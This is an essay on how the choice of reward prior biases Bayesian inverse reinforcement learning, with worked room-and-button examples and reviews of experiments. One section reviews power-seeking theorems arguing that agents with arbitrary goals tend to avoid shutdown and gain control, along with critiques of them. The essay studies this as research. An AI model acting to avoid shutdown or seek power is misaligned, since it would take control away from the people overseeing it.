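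Whether the zeros are a fault depends on the task. If an expert cares only about which room it is in, walking back and forth is never strictly the best plan, so zero is the right prior probability for it. But a learner that chose the flat prior because it had no knowledge has ruled out a patrolling night guard before seeing any evidence. The Boltzmann model allows the expert to make mistakes, so patrolling has some probability under every reward, but it remains unlikely. It is most probable when r₁ = r₂, where the two actions are always equally likely. Ten moves in a row then have a probability of 1 in 1,024, and no state-only reward makes them more likely.

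With a separate reward for each button, a patient robot should patrol whenever the average of the two "leave" rewards exceeds both "stay" rewards. Under the flat prior, this has a probability of 7/24, slightly more than an equal share. The share for staying put in both rooms is positive for any γ below 1 but shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, because a patient robot will accept any one-off loss to reach the room with the better permanent reward.

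### Experts who vary their actions

Soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts can show infinitely many policies, because each action's probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Each policy's feasible set has fewer dimensions than the box. For example, when a robot is in a single room with two buttons that both keep it there, the box is a square and each feasible set is a line segment inside it. Lazzati and Metelli compare policies by the lengths of these segments.

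Take a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 who presses the first button with probability p. The two rewards are (1 − γ)V + log p and (1 − γ)V + log(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other removes V:

r(first) − r(second) = log( p/(1 − p) ).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the first button. Each policy thus corresponds to a line parallel to the diagonal of the square, and the more decisive the expert, the farther the line is from the diagonal. Measured by how much of the second reward's range it covers, the part inside the square has length

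2 − |log( p/(1 − p) )|,

or zero if that number is negative. An expert who presses each button half the time has a line of length 2. An expert who presses the first button a third of the time has one of length 2 − log 2, or about 1.31. Lazzati and Metelli use these two values as their proof. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 gives the same lines, since the two buttons lead to the same place and only their rewards differ.

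By the formula, the length reaches zero when the log-odds reach 2, at p = 0.88. An expert who presses one button nine times in ten therefore has no feasible reward in the box, and a learner with a flat prior who knew that expert's policy exactly would have no rewards to average. Doubling the width of the box raises the limit to p = 0.98. Choosing a width therefore means assuming a limit on how decisive a soft-optimal expert can be.

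### Averaging over environments

The bias in the one-way rooms favours whichever button leads to the room with two permanent rewards. If someone crosses the wires in room 1, so that "stay" moves the robot and "leave" keeps it there, the shares swap. If a learner thinks both wirings are equally likely, each button in room 1 is optimal with probability 1/2, and each of the four policies has a share of 1/4.

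Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version of this. If the transition probabilities are also random, with every set of them equally likely, the flat prior gives all deterministic policies the same expected volume. For any two policies, the proof pairs each environment with another in which the two policies' actions have swapped consequences. This swaps the policies' volumes, and since both environments are equally likely, the expected volumes are equal. The argument uses only the box's symmetry between actions, so it works for any prior under which rewards are independent and identically distributed.

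This averaging doesn't help a learner who knows how its environment works. The feasible set depends on the transitions, so once the learner knows them, the relevant volumes are the ones in that environment. The shares in this one are still 1/6 and 1/3, even though another wiring would have favoured the other button. The average also includes few unbiased environments. In both wirings of the two rooms, the policies that reach room 2 get two thirds of the weight, and averaging only hides which button gets the robot there.

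For experts who vary their actions, the prior is uneven even when averaged over transitions. When a room is the only state, every action leads back to it, so there is only one possible set of transitions, and averaging leaves the lines of length 2 and 1.31 unchanged.

### Flat in which variable?

The flat prior applies the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no evidence should give every possibility the same probability. This is straightforward for a die, which has an obvious list of possibilities, but ambiguous for a continuous quantity, because an even spread over one variable is usually uneven over another that carries the same information.

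Joseph Bertrand gave the best-known example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. In *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994), Marinoff replies that the question is vaguely posed and works with clearly stated versions instead.

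If Marinoff is right, the flat prior correctly answers one clearly stated question, namely which policies experts would show if their rewards were spread evenly over the box. But knowing nothing about an expert's reward is no reason to think that experts' rewards are spread that way. Ramachandran and Amir's appeal to maximum entropy doesn't settle the matter, because the entropy of a continuous distribution also depends on which variable is used. The flat prior has the highest possible entropy among priors on the box, but the distribution it induces over the patient robot's four policies has an entropy of 1.92 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even distribution.

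*An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (Jeffreys, 1946) gives a rule for choosing a prior that produces the same distribution whichever variables describe the model. It applies to models whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to a small change in the parameter. (With several parameters, the rule uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix.) For the expert with two buttons, the density of p is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Applying the rule to the log-odds instead of p gives the same distribution.

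The choice makes a large difference even with one room and two buttons. These figures are new working, for a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1:

| Prior | Chance that p is between 1/3 and 2/3 | Chance that the expert presses one button more than 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over rewards in the box | 0.57 | 0 |
| Flat over p | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Jeffreys | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The first prior puts most of its probability on experts who hardly care which button they press, and the last puts nearly half on very decisive experts, though someone could describe any of the three as uninformative.

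However, Jeffreys's rule can't supply a prior over whole reward functions. A soft-optimal expert's data contain no information about V, so the determinant is zero at every reward and the rule gives no density. An optimal expert's policy is constant inside each cone and jumps at the edges, so its probabilities don't change smoothly with the reward. At best, the rule can spread weight over policies, but it doesn't determine how to weight the different V that fit a policy, and these lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

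Although there are only finitely many deterministic policies, counting them still requires deciding which differences count. Suppose the robot with the one-way door always starts in room 1. If it stays there, it never shows which button it would press in room 2, so the two "stay" policies produce identical demonstrations. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) treats such policies as a single point, because each action is taken in each state as often under one policy as under the other. In the drawing, the two blunt corners at the top merge, and the polygon becomes the full equilateral triangle with three equal corners.

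A patient expert who starts in room 1 can therefore show three different behaviours, and the flat prior gives each of them 1/3. Lazzati and Metelli count what the policy would do from every state, which gives four policies, and the flat prior is uneven over those. A prior that gave each of the four policies 1/4 would be uneven over the behaviours a learner could see, with 1/2 for staying in room 1 and 1/4 for each of the other two.

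## Which policies does a flat prior favour, and do experts show them?

Lazzati and Metelli proved that the flat prior does not give every policy equal weight in some environments, but they make no claim about which policies experts show. They propose another prior as a mathematical tool and say they do not assume that an expert's reward follows it.

The proof therefore does not establish whether the flat prior is biased. If experts showed each policy exactly as often as random rewards from the box make it optimal, the flat prior would be correct and equal weights would be biased. To judge the flat prior, we need to know which policies it favours and how often experts show them.

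### One option against ninety-nine

Take the two rooms with the one-way door again, but give room 2 n buttons instead of two. All of them keep the robot in room 2, and they pay rewards y₁, …, yₙ. As before, x is the reward for staying in room 1 and q is the one-off reward for leaving it. As γ approaches 1, the robot should stay in room 1 only if x is larger than every y. By the same ranking argument as with two buttons, each of these n + 1 rewards is equally likely to be the largest:

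probability of staying in room 1 = 1/(n + 1).

With 99 buttons, that is 1%. For a less patient robot, the largest of the n rewards averages (n − 1)/(n + 1), and the argument used earlier for two buttons gives

probability of staying in room 1 = 1/2 − γ(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

With 99 buttons this comes to 5.9% at γ = 0.9 and 1.5% at γ = 0.99. (Both formulas are new calculations, not published results.)

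An expert who settles in room 1 commits to one outcome and gives up 99 others. Before seeing any demonstration, a learner with a flat prior assigns this behaviour a probability of 1/100. Weighting all 198 deterministic policies equally would give it a probability of 1/2, because half of them stay in room 1. The flat prior instead gives 1/100 to each policy that leaves and 1/9,900 to each that stays.

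However, an expert who leaves room 1 for one particular button is just as improbable. A robot that starts in room 1 can show a hundred behaviours, and the flat prior gives each 1%. The prior does not penalise early commitment as such. Leaving is likely only because it covers 99 of the hundred behaviours.

Whether odds of 99 to 1 are sensible depends on whether the buttons differ in ways that matter to experts. Suppose the buttons come in k kinds, and buttons of the same kind always give the same reward. The probability of staying is then 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 if all 99 are alike.

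### The symmetry behind the odds

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general theorems about this pattern. They wanted to know whether AI systems with arbitrary goals would tend to avoid shutdown and gain control over their surroundings. In their main example, an agent chooses once between a region on the left, a region on the right and a shutdown state it can never leave. The right-hand region offers everything the left-hand one does, and the agent can stay in either of the right-hand region's two inner states but in only one on the left.

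If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of the matching right-hand states makes going right strictly better. This is because the rewards that made going left attractive are now on the right. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So of all the ways to distribute a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour going right as favour going left.

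The argument needs two conditions. Relabelling the states must turn the options that follow one action into some or all of the options that follow the other, and the agent must have no way to reach the states that follow either action except by taking that action. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy. The requirement is weaker for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because only the cycles in which it can end up have to match, not the routes to them. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one given state permanently when it could stay in several others instead. Shutdown is one of many such states, so Turner and colleagues conclude that the agent tends to avoid it.

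They also define a state's power as the average, over random rewards, of the best value that the agent can get from there, leaving out the reward of the state itself:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

R(s) is the reward of state s, and V*(s) is the highest value available from s. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state scores 1/2, the average of one draw. An inner state on the right scores 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

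These theorems count rearrangements of rewards, and the counts can be read as probabilities only if every rearrangement is equally likely. This holds for the flat prior and for any other prior that draws all the rewards independently from one distribution.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) gave a lower bound on the odds in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If each reward function that leads to an outcome in set A has n rearrangements that lead to set B instead, and all the rearranged reward functions are distinct, then at least n times as many reward functions lead to B as to A. In the one-way rooms, swapping x with each y in turn converts one reward function that makes a patient robot stay into n that make it leave. The theorem therefore gives odds of at least n to 1 for leaving, and the calculation above shows that they are exactly n to 1.

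The result also applies to agents that don't plan perfectly. One example is the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. For a player who picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead to avoiding "down" as to choosing it. The same holds for a learner that tries out actions and estimates their rewards. The theorem doesn't apply to a player who presses "down" whatever the rewards are, and some experts may act out of habit in this way.

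The answer also depends on whether the random rewards are attached to actions or to the game's endings. If every first move except "down" killed the player, someone guided by random rewards for the first action would still rarely choose "down". Someone guided by random rewards for endings would usually choose it, since most endings can be reached only by staying alive.

### Do random rewards describe anyone?

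The main dispute over these theorems is whether counting rearrangements of rewards predicts what any real agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though many rearrangements of those values would lead it to choose another state.

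This objection is weaker against a prior than against a prediction. The expert has one definite reward, and a learner with a flat prior uses the count only because that reward is unknown. But the count is a good guide only if there is no reason to think some rearrangements more likely than others, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that there usually is. People choose the rewards of artificial agents with some purpose in mind, so we can't predict what those agents will do from a theorem that leaves out these choices. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't make seeking power the best plan.

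For inverse reinforcement learning, I think the concession matters more than the reply.

Someone chose the expert as worth learning from, and that already makes some rewards more likely than most of their rearrangements. For example, a learner watching a taxi driver has good reason to expect the driver's reward to depend more on passengers than on lamp posts.

Thorstad's other example is a stronger objection to a flat prior. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to go there. One response is to accept this, in which case anyone could make an agent harmless by adding states. The other is to say that a sensible agent would see the states as much the same, which abandons the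 counting argument. The 99 identical buttons raise the same problem. In both cases, what a flat prior favours depends partly on how finely the person describing the environment divides it into states.

Equal weights face a similar objection. Adding a second "leave" button in room 1 cuts the share of policies that stay there from one half to one third, while copying the buttons in room 2 leaves the share at one half. For a patient robot, the second "leave" button doesn't change the flat prior's figure, because one-off rewards don't count.

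*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) responds to the objection that the theorems ignore how an agent came to have its goals. It assumes that the agent learned a goal in training, and draws that goal uniformly from all those compatible with the training data. This set closely resembles the feasible set. Some changes to the goal lead the agent to avoid shutdown without altering any reward it received in training, so the counting argument still works within the set. But the argument still depends on the uniform draw, and so on the assumption that Thorstad disputes.

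*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no such all-purpose goal can rank every pair of options, which leaves many choices unranked. A flat prior, by contrast, always produces definite odds, even in environments where no symmetry argument supports them.

### What does an arbitrary policy look like?

Giving every policy equal weight also has implausible consequences in larger environments. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations use a 10-by-10 grid and five actions (a step in each of four directions, and standing still). That allows 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

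Pick one of them at random and follow it. In each new cell, the agent has a 1/5 chance of standing still for ever. It has another 1/5 chance of stepping back to the cell it came from, which sends it forward again, so that it paces between the two for ever. The chance of reaching yet another new cell is therefore at most 3/5. From the starting cell it is at most 4/5, so the average number of new cells is at most

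0.8 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 2.

After that, the agent stands still or moves in a loop. Away from the walls, at least 40% of policies end in a loop.

When the reward for each action in each cell is drawn at random, a very patient expert looks for the highest reward per step, wherever it is. The best of the 100 rewards for standing still averages 0.98. Pacing between two neighbouring cells gives the average of two rewards, and the best of the 180 such pairs is only about 0.91. In more than nine draws out of ten, the expert walks to one cell and stays there.

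| What happens on the grid | Random policy | Patient expert with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in a loop, away from the walls | at least 40% | under 10% |
| Walks from one corner to the opposite corner and stops | under 1 in 7,000 | about 1 in 100 |

These figures are also new estimates. They support the flat prior if experts pursue destinations. Lazzati and Metelli's demonstrator seems to do this, since it moves right for a few steps and then stops, but they chose that path as an illustration, so it is not evidence about real experts. Their simulation uses a discount factor of 0.7, which shrinks a reward ten steps away to 3% of its size, so an expert with random rewards would also tend to settle closer to the start.

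Making rewards sparse does not always make behaviour look more purposeful. Suppose that only one action in one cell, picked at random, has a positive reward. At least about three quarters of the actions are moves to another cell, and if one of those is rewarded, the expert should make the move, step back and repeat this forever. If the reward is instead for being in a particular cell, every expert walks there and stays.

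### Random rewards against random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turned this contrast into a score. They compare how often a policy comes up in two kinds of random draw:

G(π) = P(π is the optimal policy for a random reward) / P(π is a randomly chosen policy).

When rewards are uniform between −1 and +1, G equals the weight the flat prior gives a policy divided by the weight it would have if all policies were weighted equally. In the one-way rooms with 99 buttons, G is 1.98 for each policy that leaves room 1 and 0.02 for each policy that stays. Lazzati and Metelli regard such departures from equal weights as bias, while Xu and Rivera regard a high G as a sign that the policy pursues a goal.

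Both readings are partly right. Aimless policies score low because few rewards make them optimal. But an expert who stays in room 1 because it is the best place to be has a clear goal, and scores low only because staying there means turning down so many alternatives.

Nobody can list every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the score, G, with a classifier. If half of the policies come from random rewards, and the classifier gives a policy probability P of having come from one, then G = P/(1 − P). They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. For half of the environments they computed an optimal policy for random rewards on a random number of transitions, and for the other half they picked a policy at random.

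The most useful feature was how often a policy stays put, followed by how many onward connections it meets and how far it travels before it starts repeating itself. Policies based on rewards stay put in fewer states and reach more states. Combining the features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did no better than a simple logistic classifier. The grid shows the same difference. A random policy stands still in 20 of the 100 cells on average, while a patient expert usually does so in one. Random rewards therefore affect behaviour in a recognisable way, but these results don't establish whether experts' behaviour shows the same effect, since both halves of the data were artificial.

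A follow-up, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, uses the game Taxi, which is closer to a job an expert might do. The driver earns 20 points for delivering a passenger, loses 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and loses 1 for any other step. The experiment trained 50 policies on random rewards for final states only and 50 on random rewards everywhere, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Policies trained on Taxi's real rewards looked more like the first group, which suggests that the Taxi task resembles a sparse goal.

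That held only up to about 10,000 rounds of training, after which the ratings fell, probably because the classifiers had learned from policies trained for just 1,000 rounds. The driver was also a program whose reward was known from the start, so the result doesn't show how common sparse goals are among people.

### Which experts does each prior get wrong?

The flat prior suits an expert who surveys the whole environment and goes to the best spot, however far away. It gives too little probability to experts who prefer to stay where they are. Suppose patient experts slightly prefer their current room, so that x is a draw from the box plus 0.5, a quarter of the box's width. With 99 buttons in room 2, the chance of staying in room 1 then rises from 1% to 26%.

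The flat prior is a worse match for experts with scruples. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. In the two-room example, a scruple is a large one-off penalty for leaving room 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0 for staying in room 1 and a best reward of 0.98 in room 2, the robot should stay only if the penalty is at least 97. The box allows a penalty of at most 1, so the flat prior rules this expert out.

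Equal weights on policies give a higher probability to an expert that stays where it is, but they make long trips almost impossible. On the grid, each additional cell cuts the probability of a trip at least that long by two fifths or more, so the probability shrinks exponentially with distance. Under the flat prior, a patient expert's chance of heading for a given cell is about one in the number of cells, whether the cell is near or far. The flat prior is therefore a much better guess for a delivery driver who crosses a city.

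## When does the bias change the learned behaviour?

The flat prior can make one kind of behaviour 99 times as probable as another without affecting what the learner does. These odds matter only while the learner is unsure which policy the expert follows. Demonstrations reduce that uncertainty, so the effect of the bias depends on which rooms the expert visits, how often, and how reliably it acts.

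If nothing changes between the demonstrations and the learner's own task, the bias is harmless once the learner knows the expert's policy. For an optimal expert, any prior that gives some weight to every part of the feasible set has a mean reward under which copying the expert is best. Lazzati and Metelli similarly prove that, for their own mean rewards and under all three models of behaviour, a policy optimal for the mean reward is also optimal for the expert's true reward. The bias can do harm when the robot starts somewhere new, when the rooms work differently, or when the learner has seen too few demonstrations.

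### An expert who has shown its choice in every room

Suppose the learner knows an optimal expert's action in every state. Take any prior w(r) and multiply it by a factor that depends only on which policy is optimal:

w′(r) = c(π_r) w(r),

where π_r is the optimal policy under r, and c(π) is a positive number for each policy. The expert's policy π_E is optimal under every reward in the feasible set F, so the factor is the same throughout F and cancels:

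∫_F w′(r) r dr / ∫_F w′(r) dr = c(π_E) ∫_F w(r) r dr / ( c(π_E) ∫_F w(r) dr ) = r̄.

Both priors give the same mean reward, and therefore the same behaviour in every target environment. If the expert has shown that it would rather stay in room 1 than leave for any of 99 buttons in room 2, the flat prior's probability of only 1% for this choice no longer matters. This argument and the calculations for the two rooms below are new and unpublished.

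The same cancellation works for soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts, except that c depends on the probabilities of their actions. The lengths of the line segments, 2 and 1.31, no longer matter once the learner has identified the segment. The exception is a weight of zero, because the mean is then zero divided by zero.

The way the prior spreads weight over the rewards that explain the same policy can still change the learned behaviour. In the example of two rooms with a one-way door, with two buttons in each room and γ close to 1, suppose the expert would press "stay" in both rooms. The feasible rewards are then those with x > y > z, where x is the reward for staying in room 1, and y and z are the rewards for "stay" and "leave" in room 2. Under the flat prior, x, y and z average 1/2, 0 and −1/2 over this feasible set.

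Lazzati and Metelli built the equal-weight prior so that every policy has a feasible set of the same volume. This prior has a different shape, with a rescaled mean reward of 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for each action it avoids.

If someone repairs the door, "leave" in room 2 takes the robot back to room 1. The two priors then lead to different behaviour when the robot starts in room 2 with a discount factor of 0.9. With the flat prior's mean reward, going back is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4 and staying is worth 0, so the robot goes back. With the equal-weight prior's mean reward, going back is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and staying is worth 10, so it stays. Changing the flat prior's policy weights would not remove this difference, because they have already cancelled out.

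*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples action values and computes the rewards from them because this takes much less computation than solving a planning problem for every proposed reward. To keep the intended reward prior, the method has to multiply the prior density by the determinant det(I − γP), where P holds the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next under the optimal policy.

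The determinant changes only when the optimal policy changes. In the one-way rooms with γ = 0.9, it is 0.01 for policies that stay in room 1 and 0.1 for policies that leave, so dropping it would increase the weight of the "stay" policies relative to the others tenfold. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. They don't say why, but a factor that depends only on the optimal policy cancels whenever the demonstrations determine that policy.

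### An expert who never enters one of the rooms

Suppose instead that the expert starts in room 2 and always presses "stay". The expert never visits room 1, so two policies fit the demonstrations: one that would stay in room 1 and one that would leave it. The factor c can differ between them, so it no longer cancels. The mean reward is an average over both policies, weighted by their volumes, which are 8/3 and 16/3 under the flat prior.

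To isolate the effect of these weights, we can give all four policies the same total weight but keep the flat prior's shape inside each policy's feasible set. We call this the reweighted flat prior.

| Mean reward | "stay" in room 1 | "leave" in room 1 | "stay" in room 2 | "leave" in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the expert would stay in room 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| If the expert would leave room 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
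| Flat prior (weights 1/3 and 2/3) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Reweighted flat prior (weights 1/2 and 1/2) | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | −3/8 |

The robot now starts in room 1, and the rooms are unchanged. With the flat prior's mean reward, staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth more than 0 for any discount factor γ′ above zero, so the robot should leave. With the reweighted prior, staying is worth (1/8)/(1 − γ′) and leaving is worth (γ′/4)/(1 − γ′), so the robot should stay if γ′ is below 1/2. Reweighting the prior is therefore enough to change the best action from leaving to staying when the task has a short horizon (0 < γ′ < 1/2).

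More demonstrations would not help, because none of them would come from room 1. The odds can also be much higher than 2 to 1. With 99 buttons in room 2, a learner that has watched the expert press its favourite button there a million times is still 99% sure that the expert would leave room 1. Reweighting still changes the robot's choice only when the discount factor is below 1/2, because the reweighted mean reward for staying in room 1 is always half that of the expert's favourite button.

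Demonstrations can reveal something about a state the expert never visits, because the expert may have had a chance to go there and declined. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues tested this on a grid of nine tiles, with a prior centred on zero for every tile. The expert walks from one corner to a goal worth 10, going around a tile worth −30. The demonstrations never include the bad tile, but their method, ValueWalk, is given the rules for how moves work, so it infers from the detour that the tile is bad.

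The goal's reward remains ambiguous in the same test. The samples include both positive and mildly negative values, because an expert might head for a goal with a negative reward to avoid collecting more negative rewards on other tiles. The goal's reward can be negative only if other tiles have negative rewards too, and the prior determines how probable that combination is.

### The same button in a rewired room

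Two learners can draw opposite conclusions from an expert who never enters a room. In the one-way rooms with two buttons each and γ close to 1, suppose the expert starts in room 1 and stays there. The demonstrations show that x is at least as large as both y and z, but not which button the expert would press in room 2.

Under the flat prior, x is the largest of three random rewards and averages 1/2. The three rewards average zero overall, so y and z average −1/4 each. The one-off reward for leaving averages 0 and has no influence when γ is close to 1. For the equal-weight prior, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives 1 to the action the expert took, 0 to the other action in that room, and 1 divided by the number of actions to each action in an unvisited room.

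| Mean reward | "stay" in room 1 | "leave" in room 1 | "stay" in room 2 | "leave" in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Equal-weight prior | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the target environment, someone has crossed the wires in room 1. Pressing "stay" now moves the robot to room 2, which it can't leave, and pressing "leave" keeps it in room 1. With the flat prior's mean reward, pressing "leave" for ever is worth 0 and pressing "stay" is worth

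1/2 − γ′/(4(1 − γ′)),

which is negative when γ′ is above 2/3. The flat-prior learner therefore switches buttons and remains in room 1. With the equal-weight prior's mean reward, pressing "stay" is worth 1 + γ′/(2(1 − γ′)), which is always positive. The equal-weight learner presses the button the expert pressed and ends up in room 2.

Either can be right. One expert might get 1 for every step in room 1 and nothing in room 2. Another might lose 1 each time it presses "leave" in room 1 and otherwise not care what happens. Both would have stayed in room 1 during the demonstrations. With γ′ = 0.9, the learners would collect these totals:

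| True reward | Flat-prior learner, in room 1 | Equal-weight learner, in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step in room 1 | 10 | 1 |
| −1 for each press of "leave" in room 1 | −10 | 0 |

The flat prior gives a probability of 1/4 + 3γ′/8 that remaining in room 1 is better than moving to room 2 and pressing one particular button there. This probability is exactly 1/2 at γ′ = 2/3 and only 59% at γ′ = 0.9, so the flat prior itself leaves considerable uncertainty about which is better.

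The flat prior's unequal policy weights do not contribute to the disagreement. The two policies that fit the demonstrations both stay in room 1 and differ only in room 2, and the flat prior gives each of them 1/6. Reweighting the flat prior so that every policy gets 1/4 does not change its mean reward, and the learner still switches buttons.

The disagreement comes from the different shapes of the two priors. Under the flat prior, the expert's staying is evidence that room 2 gives low reward. The equal-weight prior gives both rooms the same average value, so all the evidence counts against the "leave" button. Switching priors changes both the policy weights and the shape, so we can't tell from a difference in the learned behaviour alone which change caused it.

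In a larger environment, the demonstrations may miss most states. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) gives this as a main reason for tracking uncertainty, which shows where the learner can infer nothing because it has no demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on performance in 100 random grids of 64 cells. Five demonstrations of five steps each covered at most 25 cells. Planning with ValueWalk's mean reward scored 75.4, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100.

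The learner's uncertainty was well calibrated, since its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 89% of cells. But under the rewards it rated as plausible, the truly optimal policy scored only 64, while the learner's own policy scored 112. The optimal policy scored lower because it crossed cells that the expert had not shown, where the rewards were uncertain and might have been negative. These experiments compare methods of inference, not priors, so they don't show how much of the lost 25 points a better prior would recover.

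### An expert who errs, seen only a few times

When experts make mistakes, the learner can be unsure of their policy even in rooms the experts visit. In the example with 99 buttons in room 2, the flat prior's odds are 1 to 99 that the expert prefers to stay in room 1. Suppose every demonstration starts in room 1 and the expert presses the wrong button there 10% of the time. Each press of "stay" is nine times as likely from an expert who prefers to stay as from one who prefers to leave, so it multiplies the odds by nine.

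| Presses of "stay" in a row | Probability that the expert prefers to stay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 98.5% |

Three presses of "stay" are enough to overturn the prior, since 9³ = 729 is more than 99. A learner that started from even odds would reach 90% after one press, so the bias adds about two observations. Each mistaken press of "leave" undoes one press of "stay", which raises the average number of visits needed from 3 to 3.75. The number of presses needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so five are enough even with 9,999 buttons in room 2.

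These figures show when staying becomes the more probable preference. A learner that plans with the mean reward also weighs how much it would gain or lose by staying, which can raise or lower the threshold. Suppose it must act in the unchanged rooms, with γ′ close to 1, and already knows the expert's favourite button in room 2. On average, staying beats that button by only 2/101 per step if the expert prefers to stay, but falls short by 100/101 if the expert prefers to leave. Staying is the better plan only when the odds that the expert prefers to stay are above 50 to 1, which takes four presses.

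If the learner knows nothing about the buttons in room 2, a single press is enough, because the 99% probability of leaving is spread over 99 buttons and the robot would have to guess which one to press.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the expert's error rate. Suppose the true rate is 40% but the learner assumes it is 10%. After three presses of "stay", the learner assigns a probability of 88% to the expert preferring to stay. The correct probability is 3%, because each press should have multiplied the odds by only 1.5. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more generally that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. A fixed error rate is also a simplification, since a Boltzmann expert errs more often when little is at stake.

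If a policy starts with a weight of zero, no number of observations can raise it, because each update multiplies the existing weight. The patrolling night guard's policy is an example if rewards belong to rooms and not to buttons. Watching the guard for another month only makes a learner that uses the Boltzmann model more certain that the guard doesn't care which room it is in.

When the prior gives some weight to the truth, early errors usually fade. In a loosely related experiment from *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), one program watches for 2,000 rounds as another learns which of four options pays best. The observer assumes the wrong value for the other program's initial uncertainty about one option. Its errors are largest in the early rounds and generally shrink as observations accumulate. However, the misjudged prior is the watched program's belief about payoffs, not a prior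 over an expert's rewards. The observer also keeps getting relevant evidence, unlike a learner with an unvisited room.

### Experiments that changed the prior

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list sensitivity to prior knowledge as one of the field's challenges. They use "prior knowledge" to mean the assumed transitions and the features used to describe rewards, rather than a weighting of reward functions.

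Choi and Kim provide a more direct test. They divided grid worlds into regions, each with its own reward weight, and computed the posterior mean with both a uniform prior and the true Gaussian prior.

| Cells and weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Lost value, uniform | Lost value, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 cells, 36 weights | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 576 cells, 144 weights | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
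| 1,024 cells, 64 weights | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 cells, 256 weights | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The error in the weights is about four times as large with the uniform prior as with the Gaussian. Guessing zero for all 36 weights, with no learning at all, would give a smaller error of about √(36 × 0.1) = 1.9, since the true weights have a variance of 0.1. Yet the uniform prior's policies lose less value than the Gaussian's in two of the four settings. Part of the weight error may be in the weights' overall scale, which doesn't affect planning.

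The Gaussian prior does better in the two settings with more weights. This is expected if the prior matters most where demonstrations are thin, because with more weights the same number of demonstrations is spread over more regions. But four comparisons without error bars are weak evidence. When Choi and Kim plan with the most probable reward instead of the mean, the Gaussian prior loses less value in five of six settings, and the gap is again clear with the most weights (0.87 against 2.17 on the larger grid).

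Ramachandran and Amir ran their main experiment with a mismatched prior. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, they drew rewards from Gaussian distributions but inferred them with a uniform prior. The learner still recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and lost less value. This shows that a learner with the wrong prior can beat a method that returns a single reward. It doesn't show how much the mismatch hurt performance, because they report no run with the correct prior. They did compare priors in their adventure games, but only by reward error, which was a poor guide to behaviour in Choi and Kim's grids.

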